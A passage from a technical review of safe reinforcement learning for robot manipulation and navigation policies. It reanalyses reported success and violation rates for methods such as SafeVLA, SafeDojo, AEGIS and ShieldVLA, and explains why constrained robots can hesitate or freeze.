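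The percentages are all multiples of 2, which suggests 50 test episodes per setting. The gap between 46% and 74% is then 14 episodes, or about three standard errors, and is unlikely to be chance. The gap between 74% and 60% is 7 episodes, or about one and a half standard errors, so the peak could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.3. It is unknown whether the peak would be in the same place on another task. The researchers used 0.2 in their main experiments, and their headline result for this task is the best point of the sweep, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

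The same experiment included a version with the weight frozen at 0.3. It succeeded in 68% of episodes and succeeded safely in 46%, compared with 60% and 48% for the moving weight. If there were 50 episodes, the frozen weight had four more successes and one fewer safe success, far too small a difference to show that either is better. This result doesn't contradict the larger advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for a moving multiplier, because SafeDojo's weight barely has time to move.

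### Physical robots

Published budget sweeps on physical robots are hard to find. The SafeDojo researchers tested all seven methods on real Franka arms, with a box in the robot's path, on five tasks such as putting bread into a toaster. Each method made ten attempts at each task, which gives one point per method:

| Method | Success rate | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | 76% | 70% |
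| WoVR | 66% | 22% |
| WMPO | 52% | 18% |
| SafeVLA | 40% | 36% |
| PPO | 36% | 14% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS | 18% | 16% |

WoVR and WMPO train in generated video as SafeDojo does, but without a safety cost. WoVR had 5 fewer successes than SafeDojo in 50 attempts, a gap that could easily be chance. But SafeDojo had 35 safe successes to WoVR's 11, which is unlikely to be chance. SafeVLA and AEGIS had few unsafe successes but also completed far fewer tasks. The table doesn't include collisions during failed attempts, so it doesn't show which robot was safest overall.

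Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation under a limit on the probability of a safety violation, then ran them on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. This is good evidence that constrained policies can work outside a simulator. Drawing a frontier would require running several such policies, each trained under a different limit, on the same robot.

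Measuring a success-versus-violation frontier would take a lot of robot time. If one policy succeeds in 80% of attempts and another in 70%, each needs about 150 attempts before the difference is twice its standard error. A five-point curve would need about 750 attempts on a single task, and more if violations are rare. Ten attempts per setting can reveal a sharp drop, such as from nine successes to one, but can't distinguish a flat stretch from a gradual decline.

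## Can safety constraints raise task success?

A safety constraint can't raise the highest reward a robot could earn, because it only removes policies that training could otherwise choose. Several papers still report robots that became both safer and more successful. This is possible because training rarely finds the best policy and reward is not quite the same as success. One reported gain, of about 3 percentage points, may be due to chance. A filter that corrects a robot's movements as it works raised success by 17 points in one study and lowered it by about 20 points in another.

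### How success and safety can both improve

The robot in the earlier example could reach straight for a cup (90% success, mean cost 10), take a careful detour (80%, mean cost 2) or stand still. Suppose it also has a clumsy reach that succeeds 70% of the time with a mean cost of 12. The ideal policy never uses the clumsy reach, since the detour is both safer and more successful. But a real training run might end with the robot using it, perhaps because the robot learned it from demonstrations and training stopped too soon.

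If the unconstrained run ends with the clumsy reach and a constrained run ends with the detour, success rises from 70% to 80% and cost falls from 12 to 2. Both improvements are real, but the direct reach, which the unconstrained run failed to find, would succeed more often than the detour.

The constraint may also help training move from the clumsy reach to the detour. On success alone, the detour scores only 0.10 higher. With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.1, the detour scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and the clumsy reach scores 0.70 − 1.20 = −0.50, so the gap is 11 times as large and easier to detect from a limited number of attempts. Cost is also recorded at each collision, while the reward for success comes only at the end of the episode, so cost makes it easier to identify which action went wrong.

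A constraint can also raise success when training finds the policy with the highest return, if that policy isn't the one that succeeds most often. Suppose the reward is 1 for finishing the task, and one policy finishes at step 100 in 80% of episodes while another finishes at step 150 in 90% of episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, their expected returns are about 0.29 and 0.20, so training selects the faster policy even though it fails more often. A safety constraint that only the slower policy can meet would raise success by 10 percentage points while lowering the return.

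The remaining explanations concern measurement. If a paper counts an episode as a success only when the robot breaks no rule, the constraint directly trains for part of what the success rate measures. With a few hundred test episodes, the measured success rates of two equally good policies can easily differ by several percentage points. Training the unconstrained policy for longer and repeating both runs with different random seeds would help distinguish a real gain from a weak comparison.

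### SafeVLA's 3.85% gain

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA reduced the cumulative cost of violations by 83.58% and raised task success by 3.85% compared with FLaRe, which they trained for task success alone. Both figures are relative changes in averages over three tasks. Average success rose from 78% to 81%, a gain of about 3 percentage points.

| Task | Test houses | FLaRe's success | SafeVLA's success | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Cut in cost |
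|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 200 | 82.2% | 86.5% | 4.3 | 3.6 | 85% |
| Pick-up | 171 | 91.2% | 92.8% | 1.6 | 2.9 | 95% |
| Fetching | 172 | 60.5% | 63.7% | 3.2 | 5.2 | 81% |
| Average | | 78.0% | 81.0% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 84% |

The standard errors assume one test episode per house and independent results for the two policies. The difference in success is not much larger than its standard error on any task. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 7.6, so the data are compatible with no effect or a small loss. If both policies ran in the same houses, a house-by-house comparison might narrow this range.

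The number of episodes is slightly uncertain. It can't be exactly 200, because FLaRe's 82.2% would then require 164.4 successes, and the correlations discussed below imply about 190. Using 190 would hardly change the standard errors. The main results are more uncertain because they give one figure per method, with no spread between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the rule for updating the multiplier, success on pick-up fell from 92.8% to 86.2%, a bigger change than any in the table.

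The reduction in cost is too large and consistent to be chance. Fetching accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total cost, so the headline figure mostly reflects that task, but cost fell by more than 80% on all three tasks.

The results also show that reducing violations without losing success isn't easy. FLaRe-RS, the fixed-penalty policy, succeeded less often than FLaRe on navigation and fetching, by about three standard errors on fetching. SafeVLA's success rate was about 12 points higher than FLaRe-RS's on navigation and 19 points higher on fetching. This is good evidence that a moving multiplier preserved success better than this penalty did, but there is only weak evidence that adding a safety constraint made the robot more successful than FLaRe.

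If the gain is real, FLaRe must not have reached its best possible policy. This is plausible because a robot stuck in a corner accumulates cost at every step and may run out of time. Learning to avoid corners would therefore reduce both violations and failures. In FLaRe's test episodes, higher cost tended to accompany failure.

Zhang and colleagues repeated SafeVLA's training in simplified one-room scenes without the five kinds of hazard. Success on navigation fell from 86.5% to 64.5%, and safety cost rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than FLaRe-RS's 4.8. The constraint was the same, so the drop in success came from the less varied training scenes, and it was far larger than SafeVLA's gain over FLaRe. The test involves searching several rooms, which a robot can't practise in one, so the missing hazards probably explain only part of the drop.

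The larger gain appeared when the researchers replaced words in the navigation instructions with synonyms. SafeVLA's success fell to 74.9%, but FLaRe's fell to 57.0% and its cost more than tripled, to 41.5. The 18-point gap is nearly four standard errors. Constrained training may have taught the robot habits, such as avoiding obstacles, that help when it misunderstands an instruction. But Zhang and colleagues give no FLaRe results for the five other disturbances they tried, which included garbled commands and flipped images. In 81 types of unfamiliar scene from the DivScene dataset, the two policies succeeded about equally often (39% for SafeVLA and 37% for FLaRe), though SafeVLA's cost was about a tenth of FLaRe's.

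### Is SafeVLA's safety "decoupled" from success?

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that SafeVLA's safe behaviour is "largely decoupled from task success", meaning that the robot stays about as safe when it fails as when it succeeds. They base this partly on the correlation between success and cost across test episodes. For FLaRe, the correlation is −0.39, so episodes with higher cost tend to fail more often. For SafeVLA, it is −0.18 (p = 0.014), which isn't statistically significant at the 1% level they use, so they accept the hypothesis of no correlation.

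This conclusion is too strong, because failing to detect a correlation isn't evidence that there is none, and the same result would be significant at the more common 5% level. With about 190 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for SafeVLA's correlation runs from about −0.31 to −0.04, which suggests that episodes with higher safety costs still failed more often.

The data suggest that the link is weaker in SafeVLA than in FLaRe. However, the difference between the correlations has a p-value of about 0.02 if the two sets of episodes are treated as independent, so it isn't significant at the paper's 1% level either. SafeVLA's costs also vary much less, with no episode above 10, and a narrow range in one variable usually weakens a correlation.

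The tests with garbled instructions provide better evidence for the claim. In these tests, SafeVLA's success on navigation fell from 86.5% to 29.6%, but its mean cost rose only from 1.9 to 2.5. The robot failed most of the time but still broke few rules. This supports a modest version of the claim, that the constrained robot doesn't become much less safe when it fails, but it doesn't show that safety and success are unrelated.

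### How AEGIS corrects a robot's movements

*VLSA* reports a much larger gain in success from AEGIS, a safety filter that requires no further training of the robot's policy. Its full name is Action Execution Guarded by Invariant Safety, and it works as follows:

1. A vision-language model (a model that interprets images and text) receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way.
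2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and two depth cameras supply its position and shape in three dimensions.
3. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the obstacle, and uses another ellipsoid to represent the gripper.
4. At every step, the policy proposes a movement. If the movement would bring the two ellipsoids together too quickly, the filter replaces it with the closest movement that wouldn't.

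The limit in the last step comes from a control barrier function, a quantity that has to stay at or above zero for the robot to remain safe. Here it is the distance h between the ellipsoids, and the filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −10h

When the gap is 2 cm, it may close at up to 20 cm per second. At 1 cm, the limit is 10 cm per second, and at zero the gripper may not move any closer. If the proposed movement satisfies this rule, the filter leaves it unchanged.

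The guarantee holds only if the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. Some collisions still occur because the vision-language model sometimes names the wrong object, the detector can miss part of the obstacle, and the rest of the arm has no ellipsoid.

The researchers tested the AEGIS filter with π0.5 on their SafeLIBERO benchmark. Half of its 1,600 episodes place obstacles close to the target, and half place them further away along the robot's path. Adding the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.69% to 77.85% and the success rate from 50.88% to 68.13%. The reported "17.25%" success gain is therefore in percentage points, unlike SafeVLA's 3.85%. It is about ten standard errors, too large to be explained by chance.

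This result is consistent with the argument that constraints can't raise an optimum, because π0.5 was far from optimal on these obstacle courses. AEGIS also gives the robot depth cameras and a second model that identifies the obstacle, so the combined system can do things the policy alone can't.

### Why did the same filter lower success elsewhere?

*SafeDojo* evaluates AEGIS on the same benchmark with a different policy. Success fell from 52.12% to 32.38% with obstacles near the target, and from 52.12% to 33.13% with obstacles further away. The table averages these two groups because VLSA's figures also cover both.

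| | *VLSA* | *SafeDojo* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy under the filter | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations from the benchmark |
| Gripper movement | position only, with rotation locked | position and rotation |
| What counts as a collision | the obstacle moves | the robot touches the obstacle |
| Collisions without the filter | 81% of episodes | 33% of episodes |
| Collisions with the filter | 22% | 15% |
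| Success without the filter | 51% | 52% |
| Success with the filter | 68% | 33% |

The two policies succeeded equally often before filtering, but π0.5 collided in far more episodes, even though SafeDojo's definition of a collision seems stricter. The filter therefore had many more collisions to prevent in the VLSA experiment. SafeDojo's starting policy had already learned from demonstrations to avoid most of the obstacles, so corrections had less room to raise its success rate and could still lower it by pushing the robot off course.

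Results for individual tasks support this explanation. With obstacles near the target, SafeDojo's starting policy avoided collisions in at least 80% of episodes on seven of the sixteen tasks. The AEGIS filter lowered success on those seven by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 10 on the other nine. The filter sometimes helped when collisions were common. When the task was to put a chocolate pudding in a basket, the unfiltered robot collided in 72% of episodes, and the filter raised success from 40% to 68%.

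The losses probably came mainly from the robot being pushed off course. VLSA reports that its robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then failed the task anyway. The filter can force the arm higher or further to the side than it ever went in training, and the policy may then behave erratically. In SafeDojo's tests with obstacles near the target, the starting policy succeeded in 61% of its collision-free episodes, compared with 35% with AEGIS. When putting milk in a basket, the filtered robot avoided collisions 98% of the time but completed the task only 10% of the time, compared with 68% without the filter.

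Two other comparisons are consistent with this explanation. *DetAug* (2026) used a policy that reads object positions directly from the simulator. AEGIS avoided obstacles well but had low success, and many of its episodes timed out because the policy couldn't find a way around the obstacles.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes a method that makes safety corrections while π0.5 gradually refines random noise into an action, so later refinements can adapt to them. The method reached 81.62% success on SafeLIBERO, compared with 68.13% for AEGIS, but its collision avoidance was only about 5 points better (82.81% versus 77.85%). The paper's figures for AEGIS and the unfiltered policy exactly match those in the original VLSA paper, so the researchers probably copied them instead of repeating the experiment.

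Part of SafeDojo's result may come from the time limit. On two long tasks that AEGIS never completed, its episodes averaged exactly 500 steps, while SafeVLA's averaged 584 on one of the same tasks. AEGIS therefore seems to have had less time on the long tasks than the other methods. Even without the long tasks, AEGIS's success fell from 54.5% to 38.8% with obstacles near the target.

None of this shows which difference between the two experiments mattered most. The VLSA researchers locked the gripper's rotation for every model, and they suspect that freeing it would raise success by letting the robot turn through narrow gaps. Separating the causes would require running the filter on both policies with the same allowed movements, time limits and definition of a collision.

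### When collisions cause failures

VLSA and SafeDojo give similar accounts of how avoiding collisions could raise success. A robot that takes a shortcut through an obstacle may jam its arm, lose its grip or push the target away. In VLSA's tests, obstacles the robot knocked over often fell on the target or hid it, making the task impossible.

SafeDojo's per-task results allow a rough check. With obstacles near the target, the starting policy succeeded in 61% of episodes without a collision and 36% of episodes with one. Success was lower in episodes with a collision on 14 of the 16 tasks. When the robot had to put a bowl on top of a cabinet, for example, it succeeded in 97% of collision-free episodes and 56% of those with a collision. The overall difference therefore doesn't seem to arise only because harder tasks involve more collisions.

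If the policy avoided every collision and succeeded as often as it did in its collision-free episodes on the same task, its overall success would rise from 52% to 59%. This 7-point estimate is probably too high, because some collisions happen in episodes where the objects start in awkward positions, and those episodes might fail anyway.

A robot can collide with something and still complete its task. In *WBAG* (2026), another study on SafeLIBERO, a robot running an unfiltered policy succeeded but disturbed something it shouldn't have in 40% of episodes. AEGIS reduced this share to 11%.

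SafeDojo compares several ways of training the same starting policy, some with a safety cost and some without. Each figure covers 800 episodes.

| Method | Safety mechanism | Success, obstacle near target | Safe success, obstacle near target | Success, obstacle further away | Safe success, obstacle further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (starting policy) | safe demonstrations only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
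| AEGIS | filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% |
| PPO | none added | 54.1% | 39.9% | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| SafeVLA | cost budget | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| WoVR | none added | 50.6% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 44.0% |
| WMPO | none added | 60.6% | 44.9% | 55.8% | 46.1% |
| SafeDojo | cost budget | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, was trained here on task reward alone. SafeVLA adds a safety cost and a multiplier to the same kind of training, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of the constraint. With obstacles near the target, their success was almost identical, but SafeVLA's safe success was 5 points higher. With obstacles further away, a setting in which neither policy had trained, SafeVLA's success was also 4.4 points higher, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. The constraint therefore improved safety in both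 tests and may have improved success in one.

SafeDojo also had a higher success rate than WMPO, which trains without a safety constraint. The gap was 3.9 points with obstacles near the target and 1.2 points with obstacles further away. Both gaps have standard errors of about 2.5 points, so they could be due to chance, and the two methods differ in more than the constraint. With obstacles near the target, WMPO gained 8.5 points over the starting policy, so much of SafeDojo's 12-point gain there probably came from the additional training and not from the constraint.

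The strongest evidence that a constraint itself raised success comes from the task of moving a bowl past an obstacle to a plate. The researchers removed one part of SafeDojo at a time, starting the multiplier at 0.3 in every version that used one:

| Version | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60% | 48% |
| Unconstrained training | 40% | 34% |
| No task reward | 3% | 3% |

Success was 20 points lower without the constraint. In another test, removing the collision predictor cut safe success to 38%. The version without a task reward shows that a robot learns almost nothing about the task from safety costs alone.

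The 20-point gap is about two standard errors if the researchers ran 50 episodes per version. They may have run 100, since a 3% rate is impossible with 50 episodes, and the gap would then be nearly three standard errors. The two versions may also differ in their training algorithm, because the paper describes the change as replacing GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which trains the robot by comparing 16 attempts at the same task. The benefit also depends on tuning, since the constrained policy did slightly worse than the unconstrained one when its multiplier started at 0.6.

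### Long tasks

On SafeLIBERO's long tasks, where the robot has to place two objects in sequence, neither SafeVLA nor SafeDojo clearly improved success. With obstacles near the target, the starting policy and SafeDojo both succeeded in 45% of episodes, compared with 49% for PPO and 38% for SafeVLA. SafeVLA's safe success also fell, from 34% to 31%, although it collided slightly less often.

Most of SafeVLA's drop in task success came from a task in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. Success on that task fell from 62% to 36%, and the average episode grew from 405 to 512 steps. The starting policy already avoided the obstacle in 90% of episodes, so there were few collisions for the constraint to prevent, and the robot apparently became slower or less decisive. Each task has only 50 episodes, but the drop in success is about 2.7 standard errors.

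Filters can have the same problem. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) reports an average success rate of 67.5% for AEGIS, nearly the same as in VLSA. But on the long tasks AEGIS reached only 46.3%, lower than the unfiltered policy's rate. In VLSA's own tests, the filter raised success on these tasks from 35.75% to 43.75%. Similar success rates with the filter can therefore be a gain or a loss, depending on how well the unfiltered policy does in the same experiment.

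A correction has more chances to do harm in a long task. If a detour leaves the gripper in an unfamiliar position while the robot is placing the first object, the policy has to recover before it can start on the second. SafeDojo's collision predictor was also less accurate on the long tasks than on the others. It scored 91% on the ranking measure described earlier, compared with 97% on the group that includes the bowl task.

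### When violations don't get in the way

Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 to be safer on ten tabletop tasks where it already succeeded almost every time. They had it make 1,600 attempts, of which 1,577 succeeded, but 202 of those successes broke a safety rule, almost always because the robot pushed an object unrelated to the task more than 5 mm. They then found 607 pairs of successful attempts, one safe and one unsafe, that began with the same arrangement of objects.

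The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains the model to fit the movements in the safe attempt better than those in the unsafe one. Both attempts complete the task, so a reward for success alone would score them equally. The method has the same aim as constrained training but uses no cost budget or Lagrange multiplier.

The researchers ran the training three times with different random seeds and tested each result on the same 200 new arrangements:

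| Policy | Success | Episodes with no broken rule | Unsafe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 before training | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, seed 0 | 100.0% | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| DPO, seed 1 | 97.0% | 89.5% | 8.0% |
| DPO, seed 2 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 11.0% |
| DPO, average | 98.7% | 90.8% | 8.2% |

Seed 0 succeeded in one more episode than the original policy, which is too small a gain to show that safety training raises task success. Seed 1 had five more failures than the original policy. Average success fell by 0.8 points, or fewer than two episodes in 200, so the change could easily be chance. Safety improved in all three seeds.

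Simpler training on recordings of safe successes had less effect. After the researchers fine-tuned the policy on randomly chosen safe successes, 86.0% of episodes were free of violations. Repeating the two tasks with the most violations more often gave 88.0%. Success stayed between 99.0% and 99.5%. Each of these methods had one training run, and the three DPO results differ by up to 6 points, so small differences between methods mean little.

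The success rate could hardly improve here, because the original policy failed only once in 200 episodes. Nudging a nearby object by a few millimetres also rarely stops a robot from putting a bowl on a plate, whereas knocking a carton onto the target can make the task impossible. Preventing small nudges can make a robot safer, but it is unlikely to raise its success rate.

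## Why do constrained robots hesitate, freeze or give up?

Constrained robots hesitate, freeze or give up largely because they aren't penalized for doing nothing. Stopping becomes the better choice whenever training overestimates danger or gives it too much weight. Stopping is sometimes the right response, but few benchmarks distinguish a sensible stop from a needless one.

### Detecting the three behaviours

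Hesitation makes a task take longer. *SafeDojo* measures hesitation as the average number of steps per episode, but this average doesn't separate slow successes from failures, which usually last until the time limit. A robot that fails more often therefore looks more hesitant even if it moves just as fast.

Detecting a freeze requires a record of movement. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, measure how far a simulated car travels and how much of that distance is progress along its route. Zhang and colleagues count how often a robot spins or rocks without getting anywhere, a category taken from GPT-4's analysis of unsafe episodes. The constrained policy, SafeVLA, averaged 0.24 such violations per episode, compared with 4.3 for SPOC and 5.4 for FLaRe. However, a robot standing still would presumably add nothing to this count.

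A robot that gives up ends the episode, or lets the time run out, without really attempting the task. *ManiGuard* uses an engagement rate to identify robots that never touch a relevant object. Tetteh and Fleming look for episodes with no safety cost and almost no reward.

### Does constrained training slow robots down?

*SafeDojo* compares a policy before and after training with SafeVLA's method, on four groups of tabletop tasks. Each cell below gives the average steps per episode before that training, then after it.

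| Task group | Obstacle near target | Obstacle further away |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl from different places | 263 → 237 | 217 → 195 |
| Different destinations | 170 → 167 | 201 → 190 |
| Different objects | 252 → 250 | 223 → 221 |
| Two objects in sequence (long) | 465 → 525 | 506 → 554 |

SafeVLA took fewer steps than the starting policy on all the short tasks and 10–13% more on the long ones. Part of the improvement on short tasks comes from failing less often, but its successes were also faster when obstacles were near the target. Assuming each failure lasted the full 300 steps, those successes took about 146 steps, compared with 176 for the starting policy.

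Much of the slowdown on long tasks may come from different time limits. SafeVLA averaged 584 steps on one task, so its limit was at least that high, while the starting policy's figures fit a limit of about 550. When the robot had to put a mug on a plate and a pudding beside it, with obstacles further away, the starting policy succeeded in 16% of episodes and averaged 526 steps. If its failures had lasted 584 steps, its successes would have taken only about 220. That seems too few, since the same policy needed about 346 steps per success with the AEGIS filter.

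With limits of 550 steps for the starting policy and 600 for SafeVLA, successful long episodes would average about 380 and 410 steps, a modest slowdown. SafeVLA's success fell sharply on the task with two mugs and two plates, but after the same correction, it may not have become much slower at that task.

AEGIS produced a clearer case of safety without task success. On the mug and pudding task with an obstacle near the target, the filtered robot never touched the obstacle, but it ran out of time in all 50 episodes without completing the task. Without the filter, the robot avoided the obstacle in 86% of episodes and succeeded in 38%. The filter therefore prevented 7 collisions but also 19 successes. It is unclear from the step counts whether the arm stood still or kept trying to get past the obstacle.

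### Standing still costs nothing

Suppose that a completed task earns a reward of 1 and that λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Partway through an episode, continuing scores higher than standing still only if

chance of success > λ × expected number of violations from here on

For the robot with three behaviours, the careful detour passes this test as long as λ is below 0.4. If the robot estimates both quantities accurately and λ is set correctly, this rule makes it give up only as often as the budget requires, which can be often if the budget is tight. The robot stops too much if λ is too high, or if it underestimates its chance of success or overestimates the danger.

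A robot that hasn't yet learned its task has a low chance of success, so the rule favours inaction early in training. The version of SafeDojo trained without a task reward almost never succeeded and used an average of 298 of the 300 steps in each episode.

Tetteh and Fleming show how inaction can look like safety. They trained simulated cars with a cost budget of 25 and gave some of them a bonus whenever CLIP, a model that matches images to text, scored the view as similar to descriptions of good driving. On the hardest traffic setting, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4% with the bonus, but the share with no cost and almost no reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. That rise is nearly twice the fall in high-cost episodes, so idle cars could account for the whole improvement, though the data don't establish this.

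On a simulated Formula One track, none of the 20 trained policies completed the first of seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across the six training methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled. Two methods that drove further account for much of this correlation. The other four covered similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5, so distance doesn't fully explain cost.

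The bonus may also have encouraged idling, since the car can collect it at every step without making progress. One group of policies earned an average return of 31.8 late in training, including the bonus. The same policies earned 0.06 when Tetteh and Fleming scored them on the track's own reward.

### A multiplier that rises too far

A multiplier that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. SafeVLA's settings show how easily this could happen. On fetching, SPOC starts with a 14% success rate and a mean cost of 13.97. If a completed task earns a reward of 1, then by the rule above, trying is better than standing still only if λ is below 0.14/13.97, or about 0.01. The budget is 8.67 and the multiplier's step size is 0.035, so a single update raises λ from 0.001 to about 0.19. The robot would then do better to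 stand still than to keep acting as before.

SafeVLA didn't collapse in this way. On navigation, success rose rapidly even while the multiplier was climbing to bring the cost under its limit. This is probably because each update changes the policy only slightly. Training compares actions the robot already takes, so it can find small improvements, such as turning a little earlier, long before the robot learns to do nothing.

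A robot that stops moving may have trouble starting again. Cost can't go below zero, so SafeVLA's multiplier on navigation can fall by at most 0.08 per update, whereas a mean cost of 13.5 raises it by 0.39. A motionless robot also has no successes to learn from, so even a low multiplier does little to get it moving.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why multipliers tend to swing. For a policy with mean cost c and budget d, training the multiplier λ means minimising λ(d − c). This is linear in λ, so the exact solution is zero when the cost is below the budget and the highest allowed value when it is above. Even perfect cost measurements don't prevent this jump. Adding a term such as (k/2)λ² gives λ = (c − d)/k instead, which rises smoothly as the cost exceeds the budget. The multiplier can still lag behind the policy if cost estimates arrive late,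 and the robot is then penalised for behaviour it has already dropped.

Another approach adjusts the penalty using methods from control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past excess cost. PID methods, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020, also respond to the current excess and how fast it is changing, so the penalty can ease as soon as cost starts to fall. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that push cost off target. It reports smaller swings in simulation but has no tests on real robots. These methods don't necessarily make a robot less hesitant. SafeVLA succeeded less often on the pick-up task with a PID multiplier than with the ordinary one.

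### One multiplier for safe and dangerous places

The same multiplier, λ, weights cost wherever the robot is. Suppose that moving down an empty corridor raises the chance of success by 0.02 and the robot's learned estimate of future cost by 0.01. With λ = 1, moving forward is worth 0.01 more than waiting. If collisions in a cluttered kitchen raise λ to 3, moving forward is worth 0.01 less than waiting, even though the corridor hasn't changed.

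A high multiplier λ causes trouble in the corridor when cost estimates are slightly wrong or every movement carries a small risk, because it magnifies both. If the corridor were free of danger and the cost estimate were exact, moving would add no cost and the size of λ wouldn't matter there.

One solution is to use a separate multiplier for every state, which requires a neural network to predict them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the usual update makes such a network oscillate severely. Its method, which adds a quadratic penalty and trains the network towards a fixed target at each update, improved both safety and reward over earlier algorithms.

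### ShieldVLA's gate

*ShieldVLA* applies the safety term only where a learned critic predicts danger. The critic estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation, using a value from control theory:

V(s) = max over policies of the lowest value of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ) from state s onwards

Here ℓ is a safety margin, positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation, and γ is the discount factor. If V is zero or more, some way of continuing keeps the robot safe. A sum of costs can hide one bad moment in a long episode, but this value depends on the worst moment ahead. Training works as follows:

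1. A frozen vision-language model scores camera frames on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The weighted scores become the margin ℓ, after a calibration step that needs only one label per episode, whether anything unsafe happened.
2. The critic learns from these margins to predict the worst margin that will follow each action.
3. If the critic's value for the policy's intended action is above a small threshold, the update uses the task reward alone.
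4. Otherwise, the update ignores the reward and shifts the action towards greater safety. The strength of this shift rises and falls with the measured cost, like a Lagrange multiplier.

The trained policy then runs without the critic. Each cell in the table below gives success followed by mean cumulative cost over 200 simulated episodes. An episode counts as a success only if it contains no violation.

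| Method | Simple car | TurtleBot, a wheeled robot | Safety-CHORES navigation | Safety-CHORES fetching | Franka arm, reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 8%, 45.7 | 30%, 22.2 | 45%, 13.2 | 15%, 14.1 | 10%, 45.0 |
| SafeVLA | 22%, 2.7 | 34%, 14.6 | 59%, 1.8 | 34%, 9.0 | 34%, 13.4 |
| VisionCBF (safety filter) | 18%, 1.3 | 38%, 12.1 | 24%, 1.2 | 18%, 6.3 | 29%, 6.8 |
| ShieldVLA | 32%, 1.3 | 54%, 6.9 | 68%, 1.4 | 49%, 5.5 | 45%, 3.5 |

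ShieldVLA had higher success and lower cost than SafeVLA in all five environments, with success 13 percentage points higher on average. The paper reports that cost was 57% lower on average, but the figures in the table work out to 47% if each environment counts equally and 55% if the costs are added together.

VisionCBF, which filters the actions of a fixed policy, had the lowest safety cost on Safety-CHORES navigation but succeeded in only 24% of episodes, about half as often as the robot with no safety mechanism. Like AEGIS, it blocks dangerous actions but doesn't give the robot another way to finish the task.

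The row with no safety mechanism is probably a weak comparison. Its results on Safety-CHORES are almost the same as Zhang and colleagues' results for SPOC, which had only imitation training, so some of the gain over that row may come from reinforcement learning itself. The paper reports three training runs of ShieldVLA per environment, with success varying by 3 to 5 points, but gives a single result for SafeVLA.

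To test the gate separately from the critic, the researchers kept the same critic on the TurtleBot task but added its warnings to the reward as a penalty with a moving multiplier. Success was 33% at a cost of 7.8 with the penalty, and 54% at a cost of 6.9 with the gate. The gap in success is more than four standard errors. SafeVLA had 34% success at a cost of 14.6, so the critic roughly halved the cost even as a penalty, and the gate accounts for the gain in success.

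This isn't quite a test of the corridor problem, because the penalty was zero wherever the critic expected the robot to stay safe. The two versions differ mostly near danger, where the penalty version still optimizes the task reward and the gated version doesn't. The obstacle in this task stands between the robot and its target, so a robot trained with the penalty could settle just short of the obstacle, where reward and penalty balance, whereas a gated robot first learns to get clear of danger and then to continue. The paper doesn't describe where the robots stopped, so this explanation is a guess.

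### Safety estimates that are too pessimistic

A gate works only as well as the critic that controls it. ShieldVLA replaced the graded safety scores with a simple collision signal of +1 when safe and −5 in a collision.

| Environment | Collision signal only | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot | 31%, 2.8 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Franka arm | 25%, 1.2 | 45%, 3.5 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 65%, 1.6 | 68%, 1.4 |
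| Safety-CHORES fetching | 60%, 7.1 | 49%, 5.5 |

On the TurtleBot and the Franka arm, safety cost and success both fell, as they do when a robot is overcautious. A collision signal is the same one centimetre from an obstacle as three metres away, so the critic has to infer how close is too close. According to the paper, the gate came on too early and kept the policy out of areas that were safe.

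The pattern didn't hold on Safety-CHORES. Navigation performance barely changed, and the success rate for fetching was 11 percentage points higher with the collision signal, though safety cost was also higher. The paper's text says task performance collapsed in three of the four environments, but its figures show a large drop in only two.

A small amount of pessimism can greatly reduce the mean cost with almost no loss of success. On the simple car task, raising the gate's threshold from 0 to 0.15 cut the mean cost from 4.24 to 0.08, while success went from 42% to 41%. Success peaked at 46% with a threshold of 0.05 and fell to 37% at 0.20. The standard error of each success rate is about 3.5 points, so the peak is uncertain, but the fall in cost is far too large to be chance.

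The paper also argues that pessimism helps in unfamiliar conditions. When the colours and lighting changed in Safety-CHORES navigation, ShieldVLA's cost fell from 1.4 to 0.8 and its success rate stayed at about 70%, while SafeVLA's cost rose from 1.8 to 3.3. The paper suggests that the critic becomes more cautious when images look unfamiliar, so the gate comes on earlier. But neither the critic nor the gate operates after training, so this can't be the direct cause. The policy may instead have learned wider safety margins that still work when the view changes.

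### The freezing robot problem

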